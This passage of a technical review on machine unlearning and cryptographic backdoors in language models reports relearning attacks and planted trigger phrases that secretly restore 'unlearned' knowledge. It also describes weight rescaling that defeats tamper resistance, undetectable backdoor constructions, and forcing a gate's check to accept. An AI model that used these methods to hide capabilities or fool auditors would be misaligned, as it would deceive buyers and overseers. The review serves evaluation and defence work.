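|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The fine-tuning attacks each used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. One step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its model could barely write fluent text.

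On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The researchers then repeated the comparison with prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had developed and kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 models. Fine-tuning attacks therefore give a conservative estimate of the danger from prompts, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

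The estimate can also be very pessimistic. Prompt attacks raised the circuit-breaking model's score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. The gap could mean that much better prompts exist, or that no prompt can do what retraining does. An API provider who relied on the tampering score alone might reject a model that outsiders could never unlock. All the models came from a single base model, so the relationship between the two kinds of attack may differ for other base models.

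### Robust unlearning in 2026

These experiments tested the methods of 2024, and researchers have since proposed many others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes current methods as easy to reverse by retraining, even on unrelated data. It suggests that most methods alter the directions in which activations vary most, and that retraining easily undoes these changes. Its own method also alters directions in which activations vary less, and the changes there largely survived retraining.

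Another approach is to train the model to keep forgetting even when its weights change slightly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that standard NPO leaves a model in a narrow dip in the loss, so a small weight change restores the old behaviour. At each step, sharpness-aware training finds the small change that most weakens the forgetting and trains the model to withstand it. The survey reports that NPO with this addition is as robust as TAR. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of change simulated in training.

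*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) criticizes tamper-resistant training methods in general for training against a narrow class of attacks. It leaves open whether any method applied after pretraining can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

Newer tests also show that the ranking of methods depends on the attack. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, RMU was easier to undo than NPO. But in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), many models trained with gradient ascent or NPO regained some accuracy when the question followed earlier turns of conversation, while RMU models hardly changed.

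The result can also depend on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) retrained models that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictitious authors, using harmless text that shared either the topic of the forgotten material or its sentence structure. When the model had been made to unlearn with 50 steps of gradient ascent, text on the same topic recovered nothing, however long the retraining, but text with the same structure brought back the forgotten keywords after a few updates. A tester who retrained this model only on text about the same topic would have wrongly concluded that it had forgotten.

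### A phrase that restores the answers

Ordinary unlearning leaves a gate by accident, but someone can also plant one deliberately. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a supplier who unlearns material from a model, secretly makes a phrase that restores it, and publishes the weights as properly unlearned. Their main test used MUSE-Books, a benchmark in which a model has to forget the Harry Potter books. Two scores, each from 0 to 100, measure how well the model answers questions about the books and how closely its continuations of passages match the original wording.

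| Model | Questions, no phrase | Questions, with phrase | Passages, no phrase | Passages, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.8 | 46.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unlearned with NPO and a planted phrase | 24.4 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 90.7 |

Without the trigger phrase, the two unlearned models are almost indistinguishable. A standard forgetting score averages results over a fixed list of prompts, none of which contains the phrase. It therefore doesn't show whether a model has forgotten the books or still knows them and reveals them only when given the phrase.

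When given the phrase, the third model answers questions better than the original did. The supplier's training includes correct answers, so it probably reteaches some of the material as well as preserving it. This makes no difference to a buyer who wanted the books gone, because the model can still answer questions about them.

The deception worked less well in other cases. With RMU, the tampered model scored 27.5 on the questions without the phrase, while a genuinely unlearned model scored 18.7, and an auditor with both models could notice the gap. On WMDP-Bio, adding the phrase raised an RMU model's score from 31.6 to 58.1 per cent, but an NPO model's score only from 29.1 to 38.7 per cent.

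Shang and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases an unlearned model state whether they tested it for recovery with a trigger. An auditor can't try every possible trigger phrase, but Deeb and Roger's retraining test doesn't require a trigger. However, auditors can't use the test to identify owners who acted in bad faith, because it also recovers knowledge from most models that their owners unlearned in good faith.

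### Never learning the material

An alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two listed keywords, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to retain harmless documents in the data for the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation.

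One test used the 868 WMDP-Bio questions whose answers other models couldn't guess from the options alone. In another version, the models scored each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' general knowledge was not reduced.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers from the WMDP forget set, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models with circuit breaking, the best earlier defence. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of threats, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

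However, when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as effectively as the unfiltered one did. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a passage in the prompt. The attack took fairly little compute, about 17 hours on two H200 processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

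A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rescale parts of the model. Attention multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the queries by eight and dividing the keys by eight leaves every output of the model unchanged, but it alters how the model responds to further training. After this rescaling, a filtered model reached 69.3 per cent accuracy on the attacker's training data within 293 updates. The unfiltered model reached 68.9 per cent without rescaling.

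That is a serious objection to the claim that filtered models are slow to learn, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is hidden in them. The figures measure accuracy on the examples used for retraining, which a model can learn from scratch. Evidence of hidden knowledge would have to come from correct answers about facts the attacker didn't supply.

The size of filtering's advantage also varies between studies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, overcoming document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and overcoming a filter that removed individual tokens took 13 times as many. *DETER* (2026) combines document filtering with training that suppresses the subject during pretraining. At every model size, the combination scored more than twice as high on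 the paper's measure of resistance as filtering alone or RMU.

### Telling removal from suppression

A tester needs three models: the original, the unlearned one, and a control that never saw the material. After running the same attack on all three, the tester can compute

S = [A(unlearned) − A(control)] / [A(original) − A(control)]

where A is accuracy on facts that the attack didn't use. If S is near 1, the unlearning hid the knowledge and removed almost none of it. If S is near 0, the attack got no more out of the unlearned model than out of one that never knew.

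The control matters because a plain ratio stays above zero even when the unlearned model scores no better than the control. Suppose that after retraining, the original model scores 70 per cent, the unlearned model 64 and the control 35. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 91 per cent, and S would be 0.83. If the unlearned model scored only 35 per cent, the recovery rate would still be 50 per cent, but S would correctly be zero.

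O'Brien and colleagues published their models, which makes this test practical for pretrained knowledge. A tester can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and use the filtered one as the control. The filter isn't perfect, so the control may have learned a little of what the filter was meant to remove. For invented facts, the tester can train two small models, one with the facts mixed into its pretraining data and one without them. This avoids relying on facts added by fine-tuning.

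The tester should split the forgotten facts at random into T, which the attacks may use, and V, which they may not. Facts that follow from one another have to go in the same part.

| Test | How to run it | What failure to recover V leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Change the wording, format and language; ask over several turns; ask for related facts that imply the answer | Some other prompt may work |
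| Optimised inputs | Search for one string that restores T, then try it on V; adapt the search to the unlearning method | A better search may work |
| Probes | Train a reader on the activations for T, then apply it to V | The weights may hold facts that never reach the activations |
| Retraining | Train on T, on unrelated text, and on harmless text with the same sentence structure; test on V | The model may hide each fact separately |

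The first test takes little effort and catches many failures. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a good score on ordinary questions doesn't show resistance to adversarial or multilingual ones. But retraining is usually the strongest of the four tests, so a tester with little time should start there.

Retraining can fail simply because the settings were wrong. RepNoise, one of the defences Deeb and Roger tested, aims to make fine-tuning difficult, and they had to search widely over learning rates and training lengths to get past it. They chose the best settings by looking at V, so here too a tester should keep a separate group of facts for that choice. Teaching all three models some new, harmless facts also helps. If the unlearned model learns those unusually slowly, S may be low because the model is hard to train, and the tester should try other learning rates and the query–key rescaling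 before calling the knowledge gone.

The number of facts in V limits how strong a conclusion the test can support. With 157 multiple-choice questions and two runs, Deeb and Roger's accuracies have a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, so the test would miss a small amount of surviving knowledge. Salaries like Alice's allow a tighter limit. If an attack recovers none of 200 held-out salaries, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would recover fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such facts, though a different attack might recover more.

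## What cryptography can guarantee

A failed attack, such as the gradient-guided searches for triggers in ToxScreen, is only weak evidence that stronger attacks would fail. A security proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including those not yet invented. Such a proof needs an explicit description of what the attacker has access to and how much they can compute, a mathematical problem that is assumed to be hard, and a bound on the attacker's chance of success if that assumption is true.

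These proofs usually cover any efficient attacker, meaning any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, where n is roughly the length of the key. Each proof shows how to turn a successful attacker into a program that solves a problem assumed to be hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so the guarantee depends on that assumption.

### Checking a password without storing it

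A website can check a password without keeping a copy of it. When a user chooses a password k, the site stores only h = H(k), where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. At the next login, the site hashes what the user types and compares the result with h.

This is safe if H is one-way, or easy to compute but hard to reverse. A function f is one-way if every efficient algorithm A, given f(x) for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input with the same output:

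Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] ≤ negl(n)

"Negligible" means the chance eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed power c as n grows. The definition counts any input with the right output as a success, so it rules out functional recovery as well as exact recovery.

A thief who steals h can still guess the key. If the key has b random bits and nothing works better than guessing, q guesses succeed with probability at most about q/2ᵇ. If the user picked a common word as the key, the thief would find it almost at once.

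A neural network can contain a check like this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a proof that a network of simple threshold units can compute anything a circuit of logic gates can. To be as secure as the website's check, the network's weights would have to contain h but not k, and a nearly correct key would have to produce no more response than a random one. The model must also not have memorised training text that contains the key.

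A gated model still differs from a website because anyone who downloads the model controls the computer that runs it. On a website, the hash protects only the password. The user's private data is safe because the site's own computer blocks access to it, and the thief doesn't control that computer.

### Backdoors that come with a proof

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it reverse any decision by slightly altering the application.

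Goldwasser and colleagues' first result applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It uses a digital signature, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The backdoored model contains only the public key. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even if it can read the whole backdoored model. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, a property called non-replicability.

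Anyone who sees a password once can reuse it. If a gate required a signature instead, prompts leaked from one customer wouldn't open it for new questions, but someone with the secret key would have to sign every request.

This first backdoor is undetectable only to people who can query the model but not inspect it. The second result is white-box undetectability, which means that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. The other assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that noisy data varies slightly more along one hidden direction that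 involves only a few coordinates.

The second kind of backdoor is easy to copy because its key is a fixed change to the input. Anyone who compares one triggered input with the original can work out the key and use it on every other input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the lattice version with two ordinary scientific programming libraries, which shows that planting such a backdoor takes no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. However, most of these tests used an approximation of the weight distribution that the proof covers, and passing them can't confirm that the lattice problem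 is hard. The trigger is a small numerical change to the input, so the construction doesn't transfer directly to keys made of text.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues came closer to a gated language model by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues summarise the 2024 paper as claiming that no attacker with polynomial computing power can elicit the backdoor, even with access to the weights. They add that the construction is not fully undetectable to someone who inspects the weights.

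### Undetectability in modern networks

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend white-box undetectability to the deep networks that people use in practice. Both work on image classifiers.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor in the last layers of a finished classifier and add random noise to the altered weights. They prove that telling the result from a clean model is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The clean model in this proof is the original classifier with the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that such a model no longer has naturally trained weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy clean model gives the same answers as the original and contains no trigger, so a sound detector should not reject it. That standard is fair for a detector that must never raise a false alarm. But a buyer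 who rarely sees noisy weights could still treat the noise as a warning, and a buyer who has the original weights could see at once that someone had changed them.

The bound is also weaker than a cryptographer would want. It guarantees that the detector's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the network gets wider, but not how fast. For example, an advantage of 1/ln d tends to zero as the width d grows, but is still 0.16 at d = 512. In experiments with three existing detectors, the average advantage was 0.12.

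Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two common architectures, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. They conjecture, but have not proved, that detecting the backdoors is infeasible. Their triggers succeeded on 85 to 100 per cent of images in the backdoored models and 0 to 96 per cent in the clean models, so some triggers worked almost as well without the backdoor. The conjecture also assumes that the auditor can't train a clean model for comparison.

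### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

An owner who calls a gate "cryptographically secure" could mean any of the following.

| Guarantee | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell that a gate exists | A test that separates gated from ungated models better than chance |
| Nobody can find the key | Any efficient method of finding an input that opens the gate |
| Nobody can read what the gate protects | Any efficient method of getting the knowledge, including changes to the weights |

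Hiding the gate's existence matters least to an owner who sells keys, because the customers already know about the gate. But it can imply that nobody can compute a key from the weights. If clean models have no key, anyone who could compute one could detect the gate by trying it. This argument fails for the backdoors of Eggen and colleagues, who build each key from a direction that the clean model already uses to tell two classes apart. They assume that an auditor can estimate this direction, and conjecture that the auditor still can't tell whether anyone has strengthened it. If so, an auditor might find the key without being able to tell whether the model has a backdoor.

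Preventing outsiders from triggering a backdoor doesn't guarantee that they can't detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature backdoor's checking circuit from someone who reads the weights, but that person still can't produce a valid signature.

Nor does the second guarantee imply the third. Suppose that a model stores Alice's salary in ordinary weights and combines two answers:

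answer = s · private(x) + (1 − s) · public(x)

The check sets s to 1 if the hash of the typed key equals h, and to 0 otherwise. Nobody can find the key, but an attacker who has the files can set s to 1 directly, and the model then prints $83,472. The proof that the key is safe still holds, but it doesn't prevent this attack.

An auditor who finds the checking circuit in a backdoored model can disable the backdoor by fixing the circuit's output at "reject". An attacker can use the same method to open the gate in a gated model, by fixing the output at "accept".

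The third guarantee needs its own definition. One way to write it, borrowed from the way cryptographers define secure encryption, is as a game. The owner picks two possible salaries for Alice, flips a coin to choose between them, trains the model on the chosen one and releases the files. The attacker knows both numbers and has to say which one the owner used. The gate protects the salary if, for every efficient attacker,

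Pr[attacker is right] ≤ ½ + negl(n)

This is much stricter than checking whether the model prints the salary, because an attacker who can detect that one number is slightly more probable than the other already has an advantage.

### Encrypting the protected weights

Encryption can meet this standard. The owner trains a public model P without any private data, then trains a separate set of weights W, such as an adapter, on the private data. The owner publishes P and an encrypted copy of W. P is the same whichever salary the owner chose, so only the encrypted file differs. To win the game, an attacker would therefore have to tell apart two encrypted files of equal length, which a secure cipher prevents. The scheme also has no access check for an attacker to bypass, because decrypting the file with the wrong key produces noise.

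The guarantee ends when someone uses the key. The computer has to decrypt W to run it, so a customer who runs the model on their own machine can copy the decrypted weights and pass them on. An owner can avoid this by decrypting W only on their own server, but customers then depend on a hosted service, and an ordinary login could control access to it.

Encryption also requires the protected knowledge to be in weights that the public model doesn't need. Key-gated adapter routing uses separate adapters, so the model's owner could encrypt the one that reveals the protected knowledge. This wouldn't work for a Tiered Language Model, because its public and keyed arrangements use the same weights.

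*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a scheme that resembles encryption but protects much less. It finds a small set of weights that strongly affect the model's behaviour and alters them until the model is unusable. The key lists the positions of these weights and their original values, which the software writes back to unlock the model. The other weights remain readable. An attacker can use any values that make the model work again, so the huge number of possible keys doesn't guarantee security. Further training on ordinary data might find such values. A proof of security would have to rule this out, as the security of a cipher does for encrypted weights.

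### Can training produce a one-way check?

A model with a gate like SudoLM's learns to check the key from examples instead of having a hash written into its weights, and nothing in the training makes it hide the key. Khilar provides evidence that the key may not stay hidden. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, a method that reads only the weights ranked a token from the trigger phrase first in the whole vocabulary. In eight models trained with an added penalty, the overall ranking failed, but a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places the method scanned.

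Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more general argument. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x should open the backdoor and 0 if not, and suppose that the training procedure gets information about V only from labelled examples. If training succeeds, the finished model can distinguish inputs that satisfy V from those that don't. The training procedure is therefore an efficient way to learn V, and a defender with an equal number of labelled examples can run it too. This means that such training can't implant a rule that nobody can learn efficiently. The argument extends to preference pairs like those used to train SudoLM.

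Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it fired if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Each model trained on 10,000 triggers and on examples that were not triggers.

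| Rule | Backdoored model's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models with the hard rule scored 82 to 87 per cent on their training examples, so they had memorised many labels without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows what ordinary training fails to learn but doesn't establish that anything is impossible to compute.

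The theorem is less of a threat to a gate with one fixed key than it sounds, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, any one of which would contain the key. It doesn't show that someone with only the weights can find a first trigger. Kaneko also tried to get labels without knowing the rule, by using an existing trigger-inversion method to propose inputs and running the backdoored model on them. This worked with at most moderately more data when the trigger was a set of up to eight strings that all had to be present. With ten strings, most runs failed. The defender also knew the planted output, which an attacker wouldn't know if the gate protected unknown facts.

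The theorem does rule out using labelled examples alone to train a check that stays secret from someone who has seen it work many times. An owner who wants such a check has to put it into the weights another way, as Goldwasser and colleagues and Draguns and colleagues do. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove that if the attacker is free to choose any efficiently computable function, no efficient defender can reliably recognise a randomly chosen trigger, even when given both the trigger and the complete model. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Choudhary and colleagues describe this technique as still impractical.

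### Finding and removing an added check

A hand-built check may stand out from the trained weights around it. Goldwasser and colleagues concede this about their signature backdoor. They add that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, which looks more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

They also answer the objection that further training would remove the check. They prove that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent cannot change. The new network is slightly deeper and about three times the size. It runs three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote, so a small change to any single weight has no effect. This keeps an unsuspecting user from damaging the backdoor, but someone who notices the three copies could delete two and train the third. Eggen and colleagues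 report that their backdoors survived pruning, noise and five rounds of fine-tuning, but they concede that enough fine-tuning would remove them.

These replies address only part of the problem for a gate. Even a check that survives every kind of training protects nothing if an attacker can edit the weights by hand and the knowledge behind the check is readable.

### Gated language models and proofs

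As of October 2026, no published key-gated language model is known to have a security proof for its key or its protected knowledge. The evidence that Tiered Language Models are secure consists of tests of three attacks. Liu and colleagues claim that SudoLM needs an exact key match, based on thirty keys that failed to unlock it. Greenblatt and colleagues built their password locks to test elicitation and then broke the locks. *SpanKey* makes no cryptographic claims, and *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* claims only access control.

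*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* gives a bound of about 2⁻⁸⁹, but only on the chance that someone succeeds by submitting a billion random guesses to the service.
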